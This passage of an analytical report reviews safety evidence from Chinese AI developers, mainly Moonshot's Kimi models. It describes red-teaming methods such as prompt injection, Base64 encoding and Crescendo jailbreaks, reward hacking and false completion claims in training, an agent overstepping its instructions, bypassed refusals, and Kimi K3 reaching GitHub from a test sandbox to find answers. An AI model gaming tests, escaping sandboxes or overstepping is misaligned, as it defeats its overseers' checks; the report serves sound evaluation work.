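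Yan also said in the interview, "We intend to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved." 字母榜 calls this a commitment, although Yan expressed only an intention. Under his test for AGI, that intention covers every model until AI leads scientific discovery, including any that could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Neither of the two Chinese accounts of the interview mentions an exception for models with dangerous abilities. Moonshot had stated a limit of that kind, for cyber abilities, the month before.

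The word "until" is also ambiguous. Yan may have meant only that MiniMax will publish weights all the way to AGI, or he may expect to stop publishing once it gets there, because AGI would be either too dangerous or too valuable to give away. If the reason is danger, the promise contains a safety limit, although one that takes effect very late. The accounts don't settle which he meant.

MiniMax restricts its open models in some ways. 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax* describes the terms for H3, a video model that also handles images and sound. A company needs written permission if its products that use H3 bring in more than $20 million a year, and the licence limits where people may use the model. MiniMax also keeps one component, which interprets complicated inputs, on its own servers. On 23 October the company announced that it had registered some recent and future models with China's commerce ministry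 for open release and licensing abroad. These measures protect MiniMax's income and give the government a say over technology exports. They would do little to stop a criminal, who would ignore the licence and already have the weights.

Yan was proud of how widely H3 had spread. He told his interviewer that people had downloaded it about 25 million times in the previous month, and that outside developers had made some 300 new models from it in the first two weeks. One of them, built by the American company fal.ai, generates a five-second video in three seconds. Developers had used that speed to run a round-the-clock livestream that changes at the audience's request. The same speed could help a fraudster imitate someone on a live video call.

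These figures support Yan's case for openness, because outside developers found uses that a company of 500 people might have missed. Businesses and governments can also run an open model on their own computers and keep their data private. But the figures also show how little time MiniMax has to correct a mistake. If the company had discovered a dangerous ability in H3 two weeks after the release, outside developers would already have made hundreds of altered versions that it could not withdraw.

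Yan's hopes for agents went further than they had in Shanghai. He wanted AI to set its own goals during a long task and check its own results, and he saw this autonomy as the next thing for agents to achieve. "Setting goals" may mean only dividing a software project into smaller jobs, but Hinton's warning was about such jobs, since an agent given a harmless goal may choose a harmful step towards it. An agent that checked its own work would catch some errors, but if it had misunderstood what its owner wanted, it would probably misjudge the result in the same way.

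Yan also hoped that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system of any developer. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of data, and in much of it the model tries tasks repeatedly and learns from feedback. Each attempt uses computing power, so a company that can run its models cheaply can afford more attempts. More post-training could make agents safer or more dangerous, depending on what the feedback rewards. The accounts of the interview describe Yan's interest in cheaper and more capable models but don't mention using the extra training to make agents easier to stop.

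When the interviewer asked at the end what the world would look like if MiniMax reached its goal, Yan replied that AGI was too important to belong to a single company, country or organisation, and that the people who use and improve the models should share in what the models can do. He then wondered whether a world with more intelligence would understand the universe differently, and said this possibility drove him. Earlier he had talked about his grandfather, who wanted to write his memoirs but could not type or easily put his memories in order. The technology of the time could not help him, and Yan said this had made him care about AI being general. His idea of AGI starts from an ordinary need that people cannot meet, which may be part of why he talks about access so much.

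The question was as open as the one Yang was asked in 2024, and Yan also answered it without naming a danger. The omission may not mean much. The interviewer, Lawrence Burns, had good reason to ask about costs and profits, because he manages money for Scottish Mortgage, which bought about £20 million of MiniMax's shares when the company went public and still held about that much, according to 钛媒体. Both Chinese accounts of the 53-minute conversation select from it for readers interested in the business, so Yan may have made a remark about safety that neither writer used.

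### Jiang Daxin on the road to AGI

Jiang Daxin's best-known phrase on the subject is "We have no fear," from a May 2025 interview that Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost in *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments, Predicts Shift in C-End Traffic Investment*. Jiang added that the path to AGI was clearer than ever and that StepFun was confident it could build models combining different forms of intelligence. The rest of the article is about new models and what DeepSeek's success meant for companies that had been paying to attract users. Zhang does not give the question Jiang was answering, which may have been about competitors or the difficulty of the research. Either way, Jiang was expressing confidence in his company, and it would be a mistake to quote the phrase as an answer to Hinton or a denial that AI is dangerous.

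Jiang described a path to AGI based on multimodal models, which work with images, sound and other data as well as text. StepFun would first use reinforcement learning to make its models reason better. It would also build a single model that both understands and generates images. Such a model has to connect what it sees with what it makes, which Jiang considered essential for a "world model", an internal picture of how the world behaves. Finally, agents would use these abilities in the physical world, for example in self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

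Jiang was particularly enthusiastic about agents on phones and smart glasses. He said an agent must understand its user's surroundings to help with a task, and that these devices are critical for collecting the data it needs. An assistant that sees what its user sees could be very useful to a blind person. It would also hold a detailed record of the life of its user and of everyone nearby. Zhang's article does not report any remark from Jiang about how StepFun would protect that record, though this is a matter of data security rather than catastrophic risk.

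Four months later, on 12 September, Jiang spoke at an AI investment forum at the Bund Summit in Shanghai, as GMT8 Press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025) records. He predicted that agents would work for longer, move from the digital world into the physical one, and go from learning from human experience to "self-evolution". On the first point, he expected agents to take on longer and more complex tasks without human intervention, according to TMTPost's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025).

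Each of these changes makes it harder for people to stay in control. When an agent works for a whole day without stopping, its owner has fewer chances to notice that it has misunderstood the task. A robot that drops a heavy load on someone does lasting harm, which can't be undone as easily as an error in a document. When an agent learns from its own experience, people have no set of human examples to compare its behaviour with. Jiang presented the changes as a forecast of progress at an event for investors, and the two short reports of his speech mention no risks.

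Some strong evidence supports his argument for self-evolution. He said that human data is limited and biased, so a model that relies on it alone cannot surpass human intelligence. In 2017 the British company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat an earlier version that had learned partly from human games. But Go has fixed rules and an exact way of deciding who has won, and most work has neither. If a cleaning robot is scored on how much dust its camera sees, it can earn a perfect score by covering the camera. Human data is biased, as Jiang said, but it also contains a lot of information about what people want that they would never think to write into a score.

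Step 5's gains on StepFun's internal test of AI development work suggest that the company has since moved some way towards the future Jiang described. Jiang made both statements in 2025, well before Step 5. In the published accounts, he talked about the road to AGI on one occasion and self-improving agents on another without naming a danger, but he may have named one since.

### Yin Qi and AI in devices

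Yin Qi, StepFun's chairman, has focused on putting AI into physical devices, and the company's phone is part of that strategy. Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, a Chinese company that works on driver assistance for cars, so some of the devices he has in mind can kill people when they fail.

Makers of cars and phones have long tested brakes and batteries and recalled faulty products, but agents add a different kind of safety problem. A phone agent that can send messages and make payments might follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, and the phone's owner might not find out until the money is gone. That would be misuse, small in each case but possibly happening on many phones at once. An agent that carried on after its owner told it to stop would be a small case of lost control.

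An interest in devices could therefore lead Yin to either question, but it doesn't show that he has considered them. There is no firm basis for placing him on the scale, or for placing Jiang on it in 2026, so the views of StepFun's two leaders on catastrophic risk are best treated as unknown.

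## What the model releases say about safety

Moonshot published a broad safety test with Kimi K2 in July 2025 and stated a limit on cyber ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The test measured how often K2 resisted harmful requests, while the limit concerns what an open model can do. Between those releases, Moonshot presented K2.5 and K3 mainly as better at coding and able to work longer on their own as agents.

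It isn't yet clear whether the reports and model cards for MiniMax's M1, M2 and M2.7, or for StepFun's Step-3 and Step 3.5 Flash, discuss any of these risks. The table covers only Moonshot's releases, and a release's absence from it doesn't mean that its documents omit the risks.

| Release | Safety content | Tests and figures | Weapons, cyber ability, deception, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
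| Kimi K2, technical report | Safety training and red-teaming, about two of the 20 pages before the references | Pass rates for 47 kinds of harm or weakness, in five groups | Weapons and cybercrime among the requests to resist; false claims by the model as a training problem |
| Kimi K2.5, technical report | No safety category among the benchmarks | 41.3 on a test of finding software flaws, listed as a coding result | Cyber ability as a strength; agents gaming their rewards as a training problem |
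| Kimi K3, launch post | Three sentences on "excessive proactiveness" | None on safety | Unwanted decisions by an agent, a mild problem of control |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, announcement | Removal of cyber data, and a limit on open weights | 81.0% on an internal hacking test, against 90.5% without the removal | Cyber ability as a danger |

### The red-teaming of Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained the model to resist harmful requests. Staff first wrote prompts by hand on common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An "attack model" then rewrote the prompts repeatedly to try to get a harmful answer, such as by hiding the request in a role play, a story or an academic discussion. A target model answered, and a judge model used a rubric written for the task to decide whether the attack had worked.

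Moonshot ran the test with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts and analyses the answers. Moonshot also ran it on three other open models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The test covered 47 kinds of harm or weakness in five groups. "Harmful" covered offensive content such as hate speech, insults and sexual material. "Criminal" ranged from copyright violations to cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. The other groups were misinformation, privacy, and security, which included writing malicious code and revealing the model's hidden instructions.

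Moonshot put each kind of request to the models in several ways. The basic method was to ask directly. The Base64 method encoded the request as a string of letters and digits. Prompt injection added text meant to override the model's instructions. In an iterative jailbreak, the tool kept revising a request that had failed. In Crescendo, it started with harmless questions and worked up to the harmful one over several turns. Human reviewers also checked the answers, and one person reviewed all the cases in a given test set to keep the standard consistent.

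The table gives K2's pass rates in per cent, so a higher figure means that fewer attacks worked.

| Group | Basic | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Criminal | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

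K2 resisted every undisguised criminal request, but more than four in ten got through when Promptfoo kept revising them. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse, passing only 21.2% and 25.8% of the tests with revised requests. In the security group, K2 passed 43.9% of these iterative jailbreak tests, far below Qwen3's 78.0%. Moonshot deserves some credit for reporting results that made its own model look bad, and anyone can run Promptfoo on the published weights and compare the results.

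The samples were small, with three prompts for each kind of harm and each method, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. K2's scores for crime under the iterative jailbreak and Crescendo are consistent with a total of 66 prompts, six for each of the eleven kinds of harm in that category. With 66 prompts, chance can shift a score near 58% by about 12 points either way. K2's lead over Qwen3 on iterative jailbreaks for crime, 57.6% to 53.0%, therefore means little, but its lead over the two DeepSeek models is too large to be explained by chance.

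This matters most for weapons. Moonshot gives no separate score for chemical and biological weapons, so a model could do badly on them and make up for it by refusing to violate copyright. Even a separate score would rest on very few prompts. If K2 had resisted all six attempts by one method, its true failure rate for that method could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A high pass rate can also have a cause unrelated to safety. Moonshot concludes from the Base64 scores that encoding a request had little effect on the models' robustness, but notes that some prompts may lose their meaning after several transformations. A model that can't decode a request for a poison recipe will pass the test, and a more capable successor may decode the request and answer it.

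The test measured K2's willingness to help with harmful requests but not its ability, a limitation that matters even more for open weights. Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests for attack code but writes excellent code the rest of the time, while another never refuses but writes code that doesn't run. The first scores far better on a test of refusals, yet it is far more useful to a criminal, who can retrain the published weights until the model stops refusing. To judge the danger, an outsider would need to know what K2 could do with its refusals removed.

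The item in the test closest to loss of control was "Excessive Agency", which concerns a model that goes beyond what it is supposed to do. It was one of eleven items in the misinformation group and had no score of its own. Moonshot adds that some of the tests involve external tools and suit agents better, so they may have limited relevance to a base language model. Yet it built K2 for "agentic intelligence" and tested it elsewhere in the report on long tasks with software tools, where an AI system could do something that its owner can't easily undo.

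On the scale set out earlier, the test counts as addressing content safety and misuse. Its figures are published and others can repeat its method, but it has no score at which Moonshot would have withheld the weights.

### Deception and gaming the reward

The K2 report discusses deception in its pages on training. To train the model to follow complicated instructions, Moonshot checked its responses with code and another language model. Moonshot recognized that a model might write that it had followed an instruction when it hadn't. For example, a model asked for exactly 300 words might write 220 and add that the text has 300. Moonshot therefore added a "hack-check layer" to detect such "deceptive claims". A separate judge model looked for factual statements that the supplied material didn't support.

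These checks are useful for an agent, whose owner often sees only its final message. They work best where someone can compare a claim with a result. They wouldn't reveal a model that behaves well only during tests, since the test would contain no false statement.

The K2 report also partly answers a question Yang left open in his 2024 interview about who checks a model that helps produce its own training signal. For tasks without a right answer, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Some rubrics set out the assistant's basic values, some aimed to prevent reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the scorer intended), and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular cases. Moonshot said the qualities it wanted this method to improve included safety, helpfulness, creativity and factual accuracy.

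Moonshot continually updated the model with results from tasks that have checkable answers to keep its judgement from drifting, and expected this to improve its judgement on other tasks too. That is plausible for careful reasoning, but a model can be excellent at mathematics and still misjudge whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner. Moonshot could also mark certain rubrics as mandatory, yet K2 retained "the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". This flexibility may help a model avoid a clumsy answer when a style rule doesn't fit, but it is a weakness in a safety rule, which is supposed to hold even when the model would have judged otherwise.

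In the next report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot describes reward hacking by a model it was training. K2.5 can run a "swarm", in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among helpers that work at the same time. Left to itself, the orchestrator tended to do everything alone, so Moonshot trained it with a reward of three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating helpers) + λ₂ × (rate at which helpers finish their subtasks) + (success at the whole task)

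The λs set how much the first two parts count. The first part alone would teach the orchestrator to create many helpers with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second part discourages this, because idle helpers finish nothing. Moonshot reduced both λs to zero during training, so that by the end only success at the whole task counted.

The same mechanism is behind Hinton's warning, though here it is harmless. Moonshot noticed the problem and its fix is sensible, but pointless helpers are easy to spot from what they do. Moonshot presents reward hacking as an obstacle to training fast and capable agents, and in that discussion doesn't connect it with what a stronger agent might do outside the laboratory.

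### Cyber ability in K2.5 and self-direction in K3

Moonshot tested K2.5 on reasoning, coding, tool use, images, video and computer use, but none of these benchmark groups is about safety. The criteria it names for judging the model's open-ended answers, such as helpfulness, the right level of detail, attractive output and strict instruction-following, concern the user's experience. Moonshot built K2.5 on K2, and K2.5 may well have kept K2's refusal behavior, but the benchmark results don't show whether it did.

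The releases do contain a figure that matters for misuse. Moonshot's K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a test in which a model must find a flaw in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 39.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the only other open model with a score, 17.3. Moonshot took the result as further evidence of K2.5's "effectiveness in security-oriented software analysis".

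That is a fair description, though the same skill is useful to attackers. The K2 report tested only whether the model would refuse to help with cybercrime. The CyberGym score, published seven months later, measures only how well a model finds software flaws. The two aims are compatible, but neither result shows how much help a determined attacker could get.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promotes the model's ability to work through long coding sessions "with minimal human oversight". In one demonstration, K3 spent 48 hours designing and checking a small computer chip on its own, though the chip existed only in simulation.

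An early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that determine how fast a model runs on its chips. Faster kernels make further training cheaper, so this is an early form of recursive self-improvement. Moonshot mentions it in one sentence, as a sign of how well the model codes. The post instead uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an interactive web page on the chip industry that K3 revised more than 120 times.

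MiniMax, too, has presented its M2.7 model as taking part in its own development. Yan said in a July 2025 speech that models were already helping MiniMax build better ones, and he didn't mention a risk. A warning in the M2.7 release would therefore be a change from his speech, but whether MiniMax included one remains unknown. MiniMax and StepFun both listed cybersecurity among the abilities they had improved in their newest models, as Moonshot did with K2.5.

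The K3 post has no section on safety, but one item in its list of limitations is about control. Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot attributes this to training that particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks. This makes sense, because an agent that stops to ask at every obstacle seldom finishes a long task, so training that rewards finishing also rewards guessing. For example, an agent that can't get a program to pass its checks might rewrite the checks instead of fixing the program.

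Moonshot advises users to write stricter limits into K3's instructions. That may be enough for ordinary coding, but it is less reliable than removing permissions, because the agent that oversteps also has to interpret the instructions. It also leaves each user to discover which limits are necessary. Moonshot gives no figure for how often K3 oversteps. Still, it publicly attributes a small failure of control to the way it trained the model, which is more specific than Yang's remark at AGI-Next that AGI could threaten humanity.

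In the K3 post, Moonshot treats rivals' safeguards as a complication in comparing scores. A note on how it ran its in-house coding test says that 10% of the tasks triggered what Moonshot calls GPT-5.6 Sol's "cyber guard". The note doesn't discuss whether K3 should have a similar guard. Security engineers could reasonably complain that such filters also catch legitimate work, and the figure supports that complaint, though some of the tasks may have been about hacking.

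Moonshot promised in its K3 launch post to publish more about training and evaluation in a technical report. The report came out with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). By then, Moonshot had been selling access to the model for over a week, so early customers had to rely on the launch post.

Developers can also set limits in a model's licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that K2's licence added one paragraph to a standard permissive licence. It required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". This condition was about credit for Moonshot's work and did not restrict harmful uses.

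### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber data

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found material about cyberattacks and tasks in vulnerability research in two stages of training. These were mid-training, in which a model that has already learned from a huge, mixed body of data is trained on a smaller and better selection, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the data for general coding.

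Removing the mid-training material means the model is trained on fewer explanations of how attacks work, and removing the reinforcement-learning tasks gives it less practice at trying an attack, seeing it fail and trying again. That practice matters a great deal because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) seldom works the first time.

This approach suits open weights better than the safety training that Moonshot described for K2. A user who downloads a model can train away its refusals with a modest number of examples, but teaching it knowledge and skills it never acquired takes more work. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, had suggested data filtering as a possible safety measure for open models in a joint report the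 month before.

Moonshot also said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot promised to release the new Kimi model's weights by 4 November and released them on 5 November.

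To show the effect of the removal, Moonshot gave results from an internal test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version built without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. K3, the predecessor, had scored about 33%. Moonshot has not published the test, and nobody outside the company has verified the results.

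The comparison between the two versions is the most informative safety evidence in Moonshot's four releases. Companies often describe a safety measure without showing what would have happened without it. Moonshot trained a second version to find out, so most of the 9.5-point difference probably comes from the removal. It also published K3's score of 33%, which makes the result look much less impressive.

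### Why the filtered model is still so capable

The removal left most of the gain over K3 intact. The unfiltered version scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the removal took away 9.5 of those points, or roughly a sixth. Percentage points can understate an effect near the top of a scale, where there is little room left to improve. The unfiltered version failed 9.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 19%, twice as many, while K3 failed about 67%. Measured in log-odds, which adjusts for the limited room near the top, the removal undid about 27% of the gain.

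Colville reports that Moonshot attributes the model's improved hacking ability to better general coding data. This is easy to believe, because most of an attack is ordinary software work, which Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to do as well as possible. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that exploits the mistake, and correct that program until it works. Only finding the mistake depends heavily on special knowledge of security, and even there a good programmer knows many of the common mistakes.

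Some invented figures show how this can produce a large jump. Suppose an attack needs all four steps, and an older model gets each one right 76% of the time. It completes 0.76⁴ of the attacks, or about 33%. If better coding data raises every step to 97.5%, the new model completes about 90%. Now suppose that removing cyber data lowers only the success rate for finding the mistake, from 97.5% to 87%. The new model still completes 0.975³ × 0.87 of the attacks, or about 81%, which is more than twice the older model's rate.

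The removal may also have been incomplete. A filter for cyber material will miss some of it, and a model can learn a lot about security from ordinary programming data. For example, a model trained on a programmer's fix for a memory error, with a note explaining it, can learn both to repair such errors and to recognise unrepaired ones. If Moonshot filtered only the two later stages of training, as The News International's account suggests, the much larger body of text used earlier could also have included descriptions of attacks.

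Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding keeps improving. The figures support this for the kind of filtering Moonshot did. A stricter filter might slow it more, but past some point it would have to remove useful programming data, and customers choose Kimi largely for its coding. Moonshot didn't have to decide with K3.1 Pro whether to accept a worse coding model to make it less capable of hacking, which would be a harder test of the company's limit.

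### What Moonshot's limit leaves open

Moonshot decides for itself where the frontier is, since it named no score, public test or outside body to judge whether a model had passed it. It also wrote "aim", which is a weaker commitment than "will", and stated no consequence for missing that aim.

The word "absolute" makes a large difference to what Moonshot's limit allows. Moonshot defended the release by pointing out that K3.1 Pro didn't advance AI cyber ability as a whole, because Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 scores higher on a key benchmark. The gap is only 3 percentage points, according to Colville. But an outside tester ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models for cyber ability. Moonshot could therefore keep to its limit and still release a more capable hacking model than any the public could download before.

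Closed and open-weight models put an attacker in very different situations. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious use, block an account and change its filters overnight. Moonshot can't control K3.1 Pro's weights once people have downloaded them. A limit meant to prevent misuse would more naturally compare a new release with the best model that an attacker can already use without supervision.

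The limit also rises whenever a competitor improves. Suppose the best closed model scores 84% on a hacking test this year, 92% next year and 97% the year after. Moonshot could publish open models that score 81%, 90% and 96% without breaking its word. The limit would even allow an open model that could, for instance, take over a power grid's control systems, as long as a better closed model existed. In July, the British and American government testing bodies found K3 significantly below the leading models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A limit at the frontier wouldn't have constrained K3, but by October Moonshot was close enough to the frontier for such a limit to matter.

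It may even have determined what Moonshot released. Colville doesn't specify which test produced the 3-point gap to Mythos 5. If it was Moonshot's own test, Mythos 5 would have scored about 84%, and the unfiltered version, at 90.5%, would have beaten it. In that case the removal kept the open release below the frontier, as the limit requires. If the gap comes from a different test, the two numbers can't be compared, and the unfiltered version might have stayed within the limit too.

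Moonshot's argument for going so close to the frontier, as AsiaOne reports it, is that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. It also hoped to spread the ability to defend software instead of "concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". A hospital that can't send its code to a foreign company could have a local firm run the model instead. If filters on closed models do block a tenth of some coding tasks, they slow down defenders too.

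But neglected systems usually have nobody maintaining them. An attacker needs to find one flaw and can start on the day the weights come out, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on machines that may be decades old. Openness helps defence on balance only if enough defenders use the model quickly, and Moonshot's argument includes no estimate of how many would. The company could have kept most of the benefit and given known defenders a head start by giving them early access to K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights some months later.

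Other people can also restore some of what Moonshot removed. Security material is widely available, and the unfiltered version shows that this model improves when trained on it. An attacker may not even need to retrain K3.1 Pro. It can take in a million tokens at once, so he can supply the missing knowledge by including several long hacking manuals with the task. That wouldn't fully replace the practice the model missed in reinforcement learning, but it would recover part of the difference at almost no cost. Moonshot's comparison measured the model as released. To find out how long the protection lasts, Moonshot would have to give a team the weights, a budget and cyber data, and then repeat the test.

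The model's size gives some protection against amateurs. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it. K3.1 Pro is similar in size. Retraining such a model takes even more equipment, which a government or a well-funded gang could get but most lone criminals could not. A criminal who is content with 81% can instead rent the model from a host, and may not have to get past any refusals, because the outside tester found that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tester's cybersecurity questions on safety grounds.

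Moonshot's stated limit for K3.1 Pro covers only cyber ability, although its test of K2 had also included requests about chemical and biological weapons. Removing training data might work better for biology than it did for hacking, because general coding practice teaches a model little about growing a pathogen. A developer could remove most of the dangerous biology data and lose few of the customers who want a model for programming.

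The limit is somewhat relevant to loss of control, though indirectly, because an agent that is worse at exploiting software is also worse at breaking out of a sandbox, as K3 did, or getting into servers where its operators can't follow. But removing cyber data doesn't make an agent less likely to try. Moonshot traced K3's tendency to overstep to its training on long, difficult tasks, but the changes it announced for K3.1 Pro were about hacking data.

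## What outside testers found in the models

Outside testers have found that Moonshot's Kimi models will help with hacking and that they sometimes act without permission in simulations. None of the tests covered here shows a model from the three companies permanently escaping human control. Almost all of this evidence is about Moonshot's models. A search found only one outside safety test that includes a MiniMax model, and none that includes a StepFun model.

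Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), Yong, Mahajan and colleagues tested the model for weapons misuse, cyber ability, misalignment (pursuing aims that its developers or users don't want), political censorship and bias. Because K2.5's weights are open, outsiders can run such tests without Moonshot's permission.

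### Hacking tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had already tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. On the hacking test CVE-Bench, it solved 50.5% of the tasks, against 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, another hacking test, it solved 40.0%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. That result is about content safety, but it also matters for misuse testing, since a model that behaves well in one language may behave differently in another.

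In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The 41 flaws are all recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

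The table combines the institutes' results with the more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had been the most capable open model at hacking.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
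| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 finished the network attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine reached about step 15 on average. Four closed models had finished it before, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

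One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also made sure there was a path through the network. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations whose networks nobody monitors, and an attacker could try a hundred of them rather than attack the same one repeatedly.

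The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The scores in the table therefore understate how useful K3 is to a criminal, who would have to get past an American model's filters before he could use its extra skill.

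The assessment was preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as on other open models once the weights were out. Moonshot released them on 27 July, according to Forkast, four days after the assessment appeared and on the last day of the period Moonshot had promised. The published assessment contains no recommendation about the release. K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open model, so the release made more hacking ability available to people whom nobody supervises.

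UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in this field by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that is right, once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, a developer of open models has only a few months to decide what to do about it.

### Moonshot's filter and the bare weights

K3 behaves very differently depending on who hosts it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model through Moonshot's service, with its written-out reasoning on and Moonshot's filter in place. He also tested the published weights on servers run by Together, another hosting company, with the reasoning off and no filter.

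Moonshot's service blocked 98% of unsafe prompts, but also 70% of harmless ones. When run directly from its weights, K3 refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Agarwal attributes most of the difference on harmless prompts to the service's filter, which often returned an empty reply. So Moonshot runs an imprecise safeguard on its own service, and K3 itself has some training to refuse.

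The filter seems especially strict about biology, blocking 93.1% of the benign items in a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Without it, K3 answered 88.9% of the test's 1,273 multiple-choice questions correctly, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro (86.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (85.0%). Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, K3's score is not by itself a sign of a new danger. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model could guide somebody through laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies. Moonshot has presumably thought about biology questions, since it filters them on its own service, but its stated limit on open weights doesn't mention biology.

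Yet Moonshot's safeguards let hacking requests through in the government tests. The company may filter biology requests more strictly than cyber requests, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary programming. The testers may also have accessed K3 in different ways.

Agarwal's audit needs some caution. He published it himself, its appendix gives refusal figures that don't match those in the text, and he was still waiting for Moonshot's reply. He also changed the reasoning setting and the filter at the same time, so his design can't fully separate their effects.

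The research organisation FAR.AI found that K3.1 Pro almost always refused direct harmful requests, but that its refusals could be bypassed. Moonshot's own test of K2 in 2025 had shown much the same weakness. Hacking may be an exception to K3.1 Pro's usual refusals, since the model refused none of an outside tester's cybersecurity questions.

### The test environment that Kimi K3 left

On 6 August 2026 Frontier Security, an American start-up, announced that K3 had got out of a sandbox while the company was testing it on defensive cybersecurity tasks. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that K3 explored its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. It downloaded the test's files from there and searched them for the answers, when it was supposed to be solving the problems.

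Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, and the network settings let some traffic out, which Frontier said it hadn't intended. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but said K3's use of it suggested that the model lacked internal guardrails. UK AISI, which took no part in the test, called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Its representative said Frontier had offered no evidence or wider detail to support the claims (Insurance Journal, 2026). An earlier version of the story, The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, did not include a reply from the institute.

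The two sides mostly disagree about who left the opening, and both accept that the settings mattered. By Frontier's account, K3 used a connection that was already open, so "escape" is a strong word for what it did. How bad this was depends partly on its instructions. If they ruled out outside help, K3 disobeyed them, but if they didn't mention it, K3 took a shortcut its testers hadn't foreseen. Either way, it got the result the test measured without doing what the test was for, which is the same fault as the reward hacking Moonshot had seen in training.

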